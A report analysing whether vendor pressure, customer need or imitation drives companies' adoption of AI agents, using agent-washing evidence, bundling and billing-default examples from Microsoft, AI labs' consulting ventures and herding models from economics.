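# Vendor Push and Customer Pull in Companies' Adoption of AI Agents

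## What do vendor push and customer pull mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with limited human input. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that 24 of them were released or gained major new agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Companies buy agents to deal with customers, write software and process paperwork.

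A company may adopt an AI agent because of vendor push, customer pull or imitation pressure, and the question is how much of today's adoption comes from each. Vendor push is adoption that would not have happened at that time and scale without the seller's pricing, bundling, defaults or persuasion. Customer pull is adoption that starts from a problem the buyer or its staff already wanted solved. Under imitation pressure, a company adopts an agent because rivals, boards or investors expect it to, whether or not a vendor presses.

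Whether vendors or customers drive adoption bears on safety because it affects what a buyer knows when the agent goes live. A company that bought an agent to clear a backlog of refund requests knows how many requests arrive, how long each one takes and how often its staff get one wrong, so it can test the agent against those numbers. A company that found the agent inside a software bundle may have none of them. It also cannot rely much on the seller's tests, since Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents they studied. Sellers may run tests that they don't publish, but a buyer cannot read those. This is a reason to suspect that seller-driven adoption means less testing, but it is not yet evidence that it does.

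### Agents, assistants and agent washing

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived broken. An AI assistant, which answers or drafts on request but leaves the action to a person, finds the returns policy and drafts a reply promising a £40 refund. An employee reads the draft, agrees, and pays. An AI agent looks up the order, checks the date against the policy, sends the £40 through the payment system, emails the customer and closes the ticket. Both products may use the same language model, but they differ in what software the model can operate and whether anyone has to approve the payment.

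Those two differences are separate. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, treats an agent's tools as defining its "action space", the set of things it can do, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. So the shop could connect its agent to the payment system and still require an employee to approve every refund above £100. The research firm Gartner (2026) likewise distinguishes agents from assistive AI by their delegated authority to act. Mistakes also do more harm when the AI has that authority. A wrong draft wastes a minute if the employee notices it, whereas a wrong refund loses the shop money, and an agent can keep repeating the error overnight.

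There is less agreement on where an assistant becomes an agent. Staufer and colleagues required, among other things, that a system reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its own tools, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* has a looser definition, in which an agent perceives and acts on its environment with "a degree of autonomy", using tools as needed. A chatbot that makes a single database lookup arguably meets the OECD definition but not Staufer and colleagues' criteria. The OECD's experts reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together over longer periods, a distinction that sales material mostly ignores. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes agentic AI as a way of delivering multi-step AI tools into a company, and no longer treats autonomy as the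 distinguishing feature.

*Agent Washing*, a memorandum by Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Debevoise & Plimpton, points out that the word "agent" is attractive for marketing because it is loosely defined. Agent washing is the practice of selling chatbots, assistants or older automation as agents. The best-known figure for it comes from a June 2025 press release in which Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. In the same release, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic projects by the end of 2027.

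The 130 is only an analyst's estimate. Gartner's release doesn't list the vendors, explain the method, or describe a test that a vendor had to pass. Gartner also benefits from a confusing market, because it sells advice to companies that are trying to choose. The agent index can't be used to check the figure. Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 partly by excluding products that were obscure, specialised, or hard for a non-programmer to set up, so their count doesn't show how many were fakes.

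Particular products provide better evidence. In *Are Today's Agents Actually Agentic?*, an analyst's note for the Futurum Group, Kirkpatrick (2025) observed that Microsoft's documentation offered "autonomous agents" while GitHub Copilot and 365 Copilot acted as assistants. The agents of Salesforce, SAP and several others still depended on rules written by people. Kirkpatrick's standard was very strict, though. One complaint was that the products did not learn from their own work, a test that plenty of useful agents would fail.

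In June 2025 Gartner also held that models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals, but that part of its criticism is now dated because models have improved enormously. Its complaint about labels is less dated, as Gartner (2026) was still warning of agent washing in supply chain planning software in May 2026. In November, *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) reported on an essay by Palmer, a media professor and consultant, that compared what seven vendors mean by "agentic marketing". The vendors disagreed on whether a person must approve the agent's work before customers see it, which is also the difference between the two refund systems above. The head of IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, added that it was seeing "APIs being relabeled as agents" (an API is an ordinary connection between two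 programs). Palmer's essay tested no products, and its only market figures were Gartner's from June 2025, though nobody seems to have produced a better count since.

A real agent can also be the wrong purchase. Gartner said in a 2025 release that many uses sold as agentic did not need an agent. More than a year later, its analysts made the same complaint about AI developers, according to RedUSERS's *Gartner advierte que la industria de las IA no entiende las necesidades* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. In the 2025 release, Gartner suggested agents for work that calls for decisions, conventional automation for routine workflows and assistants for simple retrieval. A shop whose refunds all follow one rule, for example, could pay them with a script.

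### The older debate was about invention

Economists have argued before about whether push or pull explains new technology. According to *Pushes and Pulls*, a history of the demand-pull model, researchers began in the 1960s to explain new technology by the demand for it, whereas earlier accounts had started from science. Much of the evidence came from the economist Jacob Schmookler, who studied patents in American industries from 1836 to 1957, with the fullest data on railways. Schmookler became known for finding that invention tends to follow investment. When railways bought more equipment, inventors patented more railway equipment. But Schmookler's own position, in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, was milder than this reputation suggests and assumed an interplay between what people knew and what industry was doing. When Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological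 Invention*, repeated the test on newer data, the link from demand to invention was much weaker for industrial materials, and technological opportunity also mattered.

By then, *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) had already seriously weakened the case for demand-pull. It reviewed the studies usually cited as evidence and concluded that most of them had defined "demand" so broadly that it included other influences. A 1969 study by Myers and Marquis is an example. According to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993), the study found that the main spur was market factors for 45% of the innovations, manufacturing for 30% and a technical opportunity for 21%. Myers and Marquis added the first two figures together and reported that three-quarters of innovations responded to demand. If a factory's production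 problems are not counted as demand, the share is 45%.

Mowery and Rosenberg objected that human wants are endless, so a researcher who counts wants as demand will find demand behind everything. They proposed counting only a demonstrable shift in the demand curve, which means that buyers would take more of the product at the same price. They thought that both technology and demand matter, but that the studies could not show how much. Chidamber and Kon, who reviewed eight studies from both camps, thought that much of the disagreement came from the different definitions and models.

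That debate was about why people create new technologies. The question about agents is why a particular company does or does not use a product that already exists. Demand might explain adoption better than it explains invention. AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, a summary of Mowery and Rosenberg's paper, says that demand is more naturally connected with commercial success than with invention. But adoption also involves a seller with a quarterly target, whom the older debate mostly left out.

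The word "push" also changes meaning. For the economists, it meant the advance of science. But if a company tried an agent in 2024, found it hopeless, and bought one in 2026 because the new models could do the job, the purchase counts as customer pull. A technical advance caused it, but the company already had the problem and no vendor pushed it to buy.

The warning about loose definitions does carry over to AI agents. Every company wants lower costs and faster service, so if that wish is enough to count as customer pull, all adoption is pull. This report therefore uses a stricter term, "demonstrated need", which requires a named problem, a measured baseline, and evidence that an agent beats the alternatives, including more staff or a script. Pull can exist without demonstrated need. For example, a support team may be desperate for help but have no measured baseline.

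### A counterfactual definition

Health economists have studied a similar problem. Doctors are paid for treatment they recommend, so a clinic may be busy because its patients are sick or because its doctor is persuasive. *Physician-Induced Demand*, a review of the evidence, traces the idea to Evans in 1974 and uses McGuire's definition from 2000, in which the physician influences the patient's demand "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care*, a post on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, uses what a fully informed patient would have chosen as the benchmark. It relays the economist Fuchs's point that a doctor who decides how much care to give has not necessarily induced demand, because such a patient might have chosen the same amount.

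For agents the informed buyer is the better benchmark. A salesperson can sincerely believe in a product that does not work, and under McGuire's definition that sale would pass. So, adapting the idea:

*A deployment is vendor-driven to the extent that it would not have happened, at that time and scale, had the seller only offered the product at a price covering its cost, with accurate information.*

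The price condition excludes below-cost discounts, free credits, and bundles that include the agent's price in the price of something else. The information condition excludes agent washing and inflated promises but allows honest demonstrations. The words "only offered" exclude defaults, since a vendor that switches an agent on for everybody has done more than offer it.

The phrase "to the extent" means that the answer is a share. Suppose a firm runs 500 seats (a seat is a licence for one user) for two years, but on plain terms would have waited a year and then bought 200. Actual use, *A*, is 500 × 24 = 12,000 seat-months. The use that would have happened anyway, *C*, is 200 × 12 = 2,400 seat-months. The vendor-driven share is (*A* − *C*)/*A* = 9,600/12,000 = 80%. The hard part is estimating *C*, because nobody observes it.

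"Cost" is also somewhat ambiguous. It could mean the cost of running the agent for one more customer, or it could include a share of what the vendor spent on training the model. Running cost is easier to apply, because a model serves thousands of customers and any split of the training bill among them is arbitrary, but it is also more lenient towards sellers.

Three invented firms show how the definition sorts cases.

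A furniture retailer has 6,000 refund requests waiting, and customers wait twelve days for an answer, although the target is three. The operations manager gets a quote for temporary staff, tries an automated form, and runs an agent on 500 old requests with known correct outcomes. The agent costs the least and its error rate is acceptable to the manager, so the retailer buys it at full price. The sale would still happen if the seller could make only a plain offer. This is customer pull based on a demonstrated need, and the comparison that justified the purchase also tested the agent before launch.

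Suppose a vendor adds an agent that files emails and books meetings to the office software of an accountancy practice with 60 staff. The agent is switched on for everyone, and the price rise at the last contract renewal covered it. If the vendor had only listed the agent in its catalogue, the practice would not have bought it this year, so the deployment is wholly vendor-driven. If instead four people in payroll have a real use for the agent and would have paid for it from the start, the vendor-driven share is 56 out of 60. In both cases, nobody at the practice decided to deploy an agent, so there was no natural moment to test one.

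A company can adopt an AI agent because of imitation pressure, which economists study as herding. For example, a director at a pump company reads that a competitor has "gone agentic" and asks the chief executive for a plan by the next board meeting. The company invites bids, reads honest documentation, pays full price, and installs an agent in a purchasing department that had no particular problems. The vendor-driven share is zero because the company received exactly the plain offer described in the definition, but there was no demonstrated need for the agent either.

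Pressure to imitate other companies can come from firms that don't sell agents. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) told executives at software companies that they had three to six months to set their agent strategy or risk falling behind their competitors. These companies make business software, so even some vendor push may have begun as imitation.

The pump maker example shows that the definition is ambiguous about whose behaviour the counterfactual changes. If only the winning bidder had kept to a plain offer, nothing would be different. But if every vendor in the market had done so for the past two years, the competitor might have had nothing to announce and the director nothing to ask about. Chidamber and Kon credit Mowery and Rosenberg with a similar caution, that effects observed in single firms may not hold for an industry. The definition here refers only to the seller of the deployment,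 because a person could hope to investigate that seller's behaviour. As a result, adding up deployments one by one will understate vendors' combined effect.

Giving buyers accurate information about a product does not count as push. Suppose the retailer's manager had never heard of agents that could issue refunds until a saleswoman called. She showed him one working and said that it got about 3% of cases wrong at similar shops. Her call caused the purchase in the ordinary sense, but the definition already assumes that the buyer has accurate information. The sale would therefore have gone through on plain terms, and the vendor-driven share stays at zero. Without this assumption, almost any new technology would count as pushed, since someone has to tell buyers that it exists.

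The allowance covers only accurate information, including error rates. In an October 2025 survey by Gartner (2025), 45% of marketing-technology leaders with agents in pilots or in production said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. This doesn't prove that vendors deceived them, since 89% of those piloting or implementing agents in the same survey expected significant benefits, and some of that optimism was surely their own. Still, Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe market pressure on companies to present pilots as production systems at scale, and a buyer would struggle to detect this from outside.

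Most real purchases have a mix of causes. Suppose the retailer has a backlog in one department, a half-price offer for five departments, and a board that wants news before the annual meeting. The backlog explains one department, the discount probably explains the other four, and the board explains the date. These causes also interact. The retailer would probably have bought agents for only one department without the discount. It might have bought none without the backlog, because it would not have expanded to other departments without a first success. The shares therefore don't have to add up to 100%, since a deployment can be 80% vendor-driven and still depend entirely on a customer's need.

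### What an outsider can observe

Nobody can observe what a company would have done otherwise, so the evidence has to come from traces that purchases leave behind, such as who proposed the purchase. If a manager asked for help before the first sales call, that points to pull. A dated document is better evidence than an interview, because memory is unreliable. Judgments about origin can also differ. In a 1972 study quoted by Chidamber and Kon, Langrish and colleagues gave one another identical sets of facts about an innovation and still disagreed about where it had originated. A seller's proposal proves little by itself, because honest selling is not push.

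In Futurum's mid-2025 survey of 895 decision-makers, Kirkpatrick reported, 8.8% put agentic capabilities among their top three criteria for choosing a vendor, at a time when nearly every major vendor was advertising them. The share was 15% among companies with revenue above $25 billion. Vendors were probably promoting agents ahead of customer demand, although buyers who ask for low cost and quick implementation may want what an agent does without caring whether it is called one.

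Payment is stronger evidence of customer pull than free use. If a company pays a separate, full price for an agent, somebody there thought it was worth the money. Free use is consistent with almost any level of demand, since even a customer who would gladly have paid may be using the agent for free. Payment for seats is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company pays for a seat whether or not anyone uses it. When an agent is sold in a bundle, the company may have been paying for another product, such as a spreadsheet.

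Use after a discount ends comes closest to the definition, because the customer is then paying full price. If the firm with 500 seats keeps only 200 at full price, the other 300 depended on the discount. The remaining 200 may slightly overstate customer pull. After a year of discounted use, staff have rearranged their work around the agent, and some of their apparent need is a habit the discount created.

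Renewal adds the information condition, or most of it, because by then the buyer has seen the agent work. It is weaker evidence when the contract renews automatically, or when the agent is one line in a larger agreement the company cannot do without. Renewal also doesn't rule out imitation. The pump maker proposed its own purchase, paid full price from the start, and may well renew because the board still wants an agent. The retailer would show all the same signs. Only a record of a problem and its size, made before the purchase, would distinguish the two companies.

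## Why and how do vendors press agents on companies?

The seller's side of a purchase is easier to document than the buyer's. Few companies record what problem they had before a salesperson called, but large vendors publish their spending, prices and reseller terms.

### What vendors stand to gain

Huamani (2026) reported in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* that Microsoft planned about $190 billion of capital spending for 2026. That is more than half its revenue in the year to June. In July its finance chief, Amy Hood, lowered the figure to about $175 billion, but only because of an accounting change. In *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, Herrera (2026) put the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion, mostly for data centres.

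AI labs rent some of that capacity. According to Herrera, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing, including $44.9 billion that it owes Microsoft by May 2033 regardless of how much it uses. Such costs encourage vendors to sell quickly, because an idle chip costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, and even customers who pay little help cover that cost.

That argument is weaker when chips are scarce. Herrera also reported that Microsoft has struggled to bring enough computing capacity online, and a vendor short of capacity has less to sell each time it gives an agent away. The spending is therefore more a reason to seek paying customers than to seek users of any kind.

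Investors give vendors a reason to care about adoption figures as well as revenue. Microsoft's shares rose about 9% in after-hours trading after its July results, which included more than 30 million paid Copilot seats. An investment strategist quoted by Huamani said the market finally seemed willing to accept that "the spending is buying something real". Meta's shares fell in October after it raised its spending forecast and said its cash on hand had turned negative. AI labs face the same pressure from investors. Anthropic released the prospectus for its share offering in October. OpenAI needs business customers to meet its revenue goals and the expectations of public markets, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report.

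Agents also threaten how software companies charge. Suppose an insurer pays a software vendor $30 a month for each of 200 claims handlers, or $6,000 in all. If agents let 120 people do the same work, the bill falls to $3,600, and the vendor has to recover the other $2,400 by charging for what the agents do. If the vendor waits, a rival may sell the insurer an agent that eliminates those seats and collect the new fees itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the change as a gain on the October earnings call, saying that charging for consumption on top of seats raises average revenue per user, according to *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026).

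Vendors also gain by becoming hard to replace. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) observed that the leading models are increasingly comparable, which makes it harder to win customers on performance alone. A company that only exchanges text with a model can switch to a similar one in an afternoon, but switching takes much longer once an agent has logins to several internal systems and staff have rearranged their work around it. The vendor can then more easily justify an early loss, because it can hope to earn the money back from a customer who finds it costly to leave. Customers can protect themselves to some extent. In *IBM Validates OpenAI's Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*, the research firm Forrester advised technology executives not to make OpenAI their only model, and noted that companies are learning to split a job among several models.

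### Bundling

Bundling can raise adoption even when customers' need for an agent doesn't change. In a simple example, ten people use an office suite that each values at $30 a month. Two have work for an agent and would pay another $20 for one, while the other eight would pay $2. Extra copies cost the vendor nothing.

| | Sold separately | Sold as a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30 for the suite, $20 for the agent | $32 for both |
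| Revenue | $340 | $320 |
| Users who have the agent | 2 | 10 |
| Users who value it at $20 | 2 | 2 |

Everybody accepts the bundle, since nobody values the two products together at less than $32. Adoption rises fivefold and the vendor loses $20. It gains overall only if the added adoption is worth more than $20 to it, or $2.50 for each of the eight extra users. It could be worth that much because the vendor can report ten users to investors, and the eight have less reason to look at a competitor's agent.

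The eight users lose nothing, because they pay $2 for something worth $2 to them. Their adoption isn't vendor-driven under the earlier counterfactual definition either, since a price of $2 would cover the vendor's cost of zero. But real agents use computing power every time they work. If each user's agent cost $5 a month to run, the eight would not buy at any price that covered the cost, and 80% of the adoption would be vendor-driven. The vendor would also sacrifice more profit by bundling. It would make $330 from separate sales and $270 from the bundle, so adoption would have to be worth more than $60 to the vendor.

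But a bundle does not prove that the vendor is giving up revenue. If the two people who want the agent valued the suite at only $12, the best separate prices would still be $30 and $20, but they would bring in only $280, because those two people would no longer buy the suite. The $32 bundle would still bring in $320. The vendor would then bundle even if it did not care about adoption, and an outsider who saw only the $32 price could not tell whether the vendor was giving up revenue.

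Vendors can reply that bundling lowers the cost of trying something new. People may value an agent at $2 because they have never used one. If one of the eight discovers that it is worth $20, the vendor can return to separate prices and earn $360 a month, so the bundle was a cheap way to find a customer with a real use. This is a good argument for a bundle that is temporary or easy to decline, but it is less persuasive when the agent stays in the package permanently, since nobody then has to decide whether it was worth the money.

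### Copilot in household subscriptions

The best-documented dispute about an AI bundle concerns households and involves Copilot mainly as an assistant rather than an agent. In October 2025 Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, took Microsoft to the Federal Court over its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* states that the case does not involve business subscriptions. The case is still relevant here because it depends on what customers would have chosen if the seller had told them all their options.

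Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024. The annual price of Personal rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of Family from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft told subscribers with automatic renewal about the change in two emails and a blog post. The ACCC alleges that these messages left about 2.7 million people believing they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

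Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan with the old features and price and no Copilot. To find it, subscribers had to open their account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the plan to keep more people on the more expensive one. The extra charge was A$40 or A$50 a year, so if all 2.7 million subscribers had renewed on annual plans, they would have paid more than A$100 million extra a year.

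iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reported that Microsoft apologised and offered refunds soon after the ACCC filed the case. But Microsoft is contesting the claim. It had filed its defence by 20 July 2026, and the court had not yet ruled, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the law firm Maddocks. Microsoft admits that neither the emails nor the October blog post mentioned Classic. It argues that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary plan for people already leaving, and that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing. It also points to a blog post and a support article from January 2025 that mentioned the plan. Maddocks thought these arguments would be hard to sustain, because a later article does not necessarily correct the impression given by a renewal notice.

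Britain's competition regulator opened a similar investigation on 29 July 2026. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the British price of Microsoft 365 Personal as £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without.

The ACCC believes that many customers would have chosen the cheaper Classic plan had they known about it. If so, their subscriptions to Copilot fail the information condition in the definition of vendor-driven adoption. But the regulator has not said how many, and a business with a purchasing department might have found the plan. In their note *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung, lawyers at Wotton Kearney, describe the bundle as part of a wider industry trend of making money from AI through existing subscriptions.

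### Default billing for Copilot Business

Defaults work because customers don't have to make a decision. Microsoft's plan for Copilot Business, which is for firms with up to 300 seats, is an unusually clear example because it concerned billing for agents.

A Copilot Business licence costs from $18 to $32 per user per month and covers everyday jobs such as summarising a document. Agents cost extra. For Copilot Cowork, which can sort an inbox or prepare for a customer meeting, Microsoft charges by usage, in Copilot Credits of one cent each. Before the planned change, customers that wanted these services had to opt in by setting up a subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and switching on usage-based billing.

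In late September 2026, Microsoft announced that it would turn on usage-based billing by default from 2 November for new licences bought through resellers. Nicole Dezen, who runs Microsoft's sales through partners, said the default would reduce "billing friction" and let resellers spend less time on configuration and more on "driving adoption" and "expanding customer consumption over time" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft To Enable Usage-Based Billing By Default For Copilot Business*). At this stage, Microsoft said it would bill nothing until a customer's administrator had created a spending policy.

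Within a week, Microsoft had changed the plan. It moved the start date to 1 December and said it would automatically create a spending policy with the licence, along with an Azure subscription for customers who had none. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026) gave the default limit as 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month. The default would also apply when an existing customer added seats or changed resellers. Resellers could set the limit to zero, but they would have to do it customer by customer or write software to automate it.

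On 4 November Microsoft postponed the change again, to some time between January and March 2027. It told its resellers that it had heard their feedback and promised them at least 30 days with a test environment before the change. The default was therefore still planned, not in effect, in early December.

The $40 limit is higher than the price of any Copilot Business licence. A firm with 300 seats would pay between $5,400 and $9,600 a month for licences, and its staff could spend up to $12,000 more before they reached the limit. The firm would pay only for what its staff used, so the default is milder than bundling, where the customer pays for an agent whether or not anyone uses it. But an employee could use an agent on company email even if nobody at the firm had chosen to buy or test one. Microsoft promised a test environment, but it is for resellers to check the billing.

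Usage-based billing can suit customers. Chris Miller, an executive at the reseller ATB Technologies, told Millward that 80% of a client's users could be wasting their licences, in which case paying by use would be cheaper. Making it the default is still vendor push, because customers who wanted to pay by use could already arrange it.

Resellers' feedback delayed the default even though they would have profited from it. One possible reason is that they would also have had to deal with clients who got unexpected bills. Microsoft described the delay as extra time to prepare, so resellers may have objected to the timetable more than to the default itself.

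There is also some evidence of pull for the same products. Chris Regan, managing partner of the reseller B&R Business Solutions, told Millward that some clients' staff, including people he would never have expected to use agents, used up their monthly quota within a week and kept asking for more. Most of B&R's clients, however, still did their AI work within the basic licence. Regan is a seller and called the business "a new revenue stream", but staff who repeatedly ask for a bigger quota have probably found something useful to do with it.

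### Free use and trials

Free access can get people using a product before their employer decides to buy it. AI companies have offered products to US government agencies for $1 or less, and Microsoft includes Copilot Chat, a basic assistant, in its business subscriptions at no extra charge. In November 2026 Microsoft began to limit how much people without a paid Copilot licence could use it. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that users who reach the limit see a message saying when the feature will be available again, which may also suggest a paid version. In most organisations the user can ask an administrator for a licence with a click, and some let users buy one directly.

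Microsoft also shows resellers which clients have users reaching the limits. In its guidance, Microsoft says these users "are showing real demand for Copilot" and recommends a trial offer called "Copilot in 30".

They are showing demand at a price of zero, which does not establish that they would pay $18. The trial may help to show whether they would if the company has to make a fresh decision at the end. The number of people who hit a limit also depends on where Microsoft sets it, so a lower threshold would produce more "real demand" from the same work. Microsoft does not publish the thresholds, which can vary during the day, and administrators can neither see nor change them. Dawn Sizer, who heads the reseller 3rd Element Consulting, wanted to see which users were approaching the limit so that clients could plan their spending.

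The free product is an assistant, but a paid licence gives wider access to agents. A company can therefore make a series of small upgrades that take it from drafting emails to delegating work, without any of them looking like a decision to deploy an agent.

### Sales targets and paid partners

Vendors set sales targets for their own staff, and Microsoft's salespeople reportedly missed theirs for agents. Vendors also pass targets on to other firms. When IBM agreed to sell OpenAI's products through its consulting business, it committed to co-marketing, co-selling and "a sales number", according to Forrester. Sales targets give consultants a reason to recommend an agent even when a script would be enough.

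OpenAI has extended this approach to much of the consulting industry. In February 2026 it enlisted Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini to sell its agent platform, Frontier (Kahn, 2026). In June it announced a wider Partner Network, in which it invested $150 million, and aimed to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year (OpenAI, 2026). Partners can rise through three tiers (Select, Advanced and Elite) based on sales performance, technical capability, joint selling with OpenAI and deployment experience. KPMG (2026) announced in July that it had reached the Elite tier.

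Technical skill and experience also count towards the tiers, and buyers benefit when their consultants have them. OpenAI describes the $150 million as support for partners and does not call it commission. But companies often hire consultants to tell them whether they need a product. If an Elite partner says a client's purchasing department needs an agent, the client cannot easily tell how much of that advice is based on the department's problems and how much on the partner's interest in adding to its sales record.

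Some consultancies work with several vendors. Accenture, for example, is in the partner networks of both OpenAI and Anthropic. That gives it less reason to favour either lab's models, but it may still recommend agents to a client that would do better to hire more clerks.

### Engineers inside the customer

The most expensive method is to send engineers, known as forward deployed engineers, to work inside the customer's organisation. They study how the company works, choose tasks for AI and build the systems. In May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic set up companies for this purpose with private equity firms, which buy whole businesses and later resell them.

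OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May with more than $4 billion of investment (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI controls it, and 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators are partners, led by the private equity firm TPG. The consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey are among the investors. OpenAI agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which would add about 150 engineers, and in July it moved to buy another firm, Northslope. By the end of that month the company had hundreds of engineers, according to 赵, although it was still choosing its first customers.

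A week before OpenAI announced its venture, Anthropic announced a smaller one with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes it as a $1.5 billion venture called Ode with roughly 160 engineers. Parekh infers from the timing that both labs' hurry is linked to their planned share offerings.

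These investors bring customers as well as money. The partners in OpenAI's venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Anthropic (2026) pointed to its backers' network of "hundreds of companies". Quartz (2026) reported that the first customers of Anthropic's venture would include companies that the backers own. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) called these holdings "a built-in distribution channel".

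OpenAI also offered its investors unusual terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic*, citing Reuters, reported a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and early access to new models. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* said the return was annual, over five years, and that the private equity firms agreed in exchange to make their companies available as "a captive enterprise customer base". On $4 billion, a 17.5% return would come to $700 million a year. In effect, OpenAI is paying for access to customers. It also planned to invest $500 million of its own money, with an option to add $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*.

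The guarantee means that an investor earns its 17.5% whether or not the agents help the companies it owns. But it also hopes to sell those companies at a profit and loses money if a bad agent damages one, so it has a reason to be careful that an ordinary reseller lacks. Private equity firms may have wanted agents anyway. LexisNexis' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*, a Reuters report from March 2026, described the deal as a possible lifeline for portfolio companies exposed to disruption by AI. When an owner tells a portfolio company's manager to adopt agents, it may be impossible to say whether the cause is vendor push or the owner's fear of falling behind.

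The labs reply that demand already exists and that customers lack the people to act on it. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that demand for its model Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". In *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), Anthropic argued that community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems could gain from AI but lack the staff to build and run it. It gave the example of a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to paperwork. Engineers would work with those clinicians to build tools around the way they already work. This is a plausible account of customer pull, because the clinicians' problem existed before the vendor arrived, but it is an illustration that Anthropic wrote to launch a product.

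Staff at BBVA, a Spanish bank, had worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk before an engineer from OpenAI joined them. 赵 reported that the engineer proposed a different design, which included agents that check the output of other agents, and that the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. This looks much more like pull than push, because the bank was already trying to solve a problem and had a way to measure success. The case also suggests that a vendor's engineer can improve testing. But BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in presenting the project favourably. At 80% accuracy, one answer in five is also still wrong, which may be acceptable in a tool that advises an analyst but would be alarming in an agent that approved loans by itself.

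How an engagement begins probably matters more than who does the engineering. OpenAI says that a typical engagement starts with a "diagnostic of where AI can create the most value", after which its engineers design, build, test and deploy systems for a few chosen workflows. This process includes testing, which a default setting does not provide. But the diagnostic is meant to find places to use AI, and showing that a company needs an agent requires comparing it with the alternatives. The vendor's engineers are well placed to make an agent work, but working for the vendor makes it hard for them to recommend doing without one.

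## Why do companies adopt agents before they have shown a need?

The pump maker described earlier invited the bids itself and paid full price for an agent because a competitor had one, so sales tactics do not explain purchases like this. Economists have shown that copying can be sensible for each company and still lead a whole industry to buy a useless product.

### Herding

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. They all know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes in. The second person has a tip for B, which cancels out the first person's tip, so she relies on the 51% chance and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so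 the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up in A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains that an informational cascade begins when people do best by copying those who acted before them, whatever their own information suggests.

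To apply their model to AI agents, suppose that companies decide in turn whether to buy an agent. The agent is equally likely to be useful to all of them or useless to all of them. Each company runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It can see what earlier companies decided but not how their trials went. If the evidence is tied, it follows its own trial.

The first company has only its own trial to rely on. If it buys and the second company's trial fails, the second company has one good result and one bad one, so it breaks the tie by following its own trial and declines. The first two decisions therefore reveal the results of both trials. If both companies buy, the third company knows of two good results and will buy even if its own trial fails. The fourth company learns nothing from that purchase, so it is in the same position as the third and also buys, as does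 every company after it. If the first two companies disagree, their results cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade of buying starts once purchases outnumber refusals by two, and a cascade of refusals starts once the reverse is true.

Now suppose the agent is useless. Each trial has a 30% chance of wrongly favouring it, so the first two companies both buy with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They both decline with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They disagree with probability 0.42, in which case the process restarts. If *P* is the probability that the industry ends up buying, then *P* = 0.09 + 0.42*P*. This gives *P* = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

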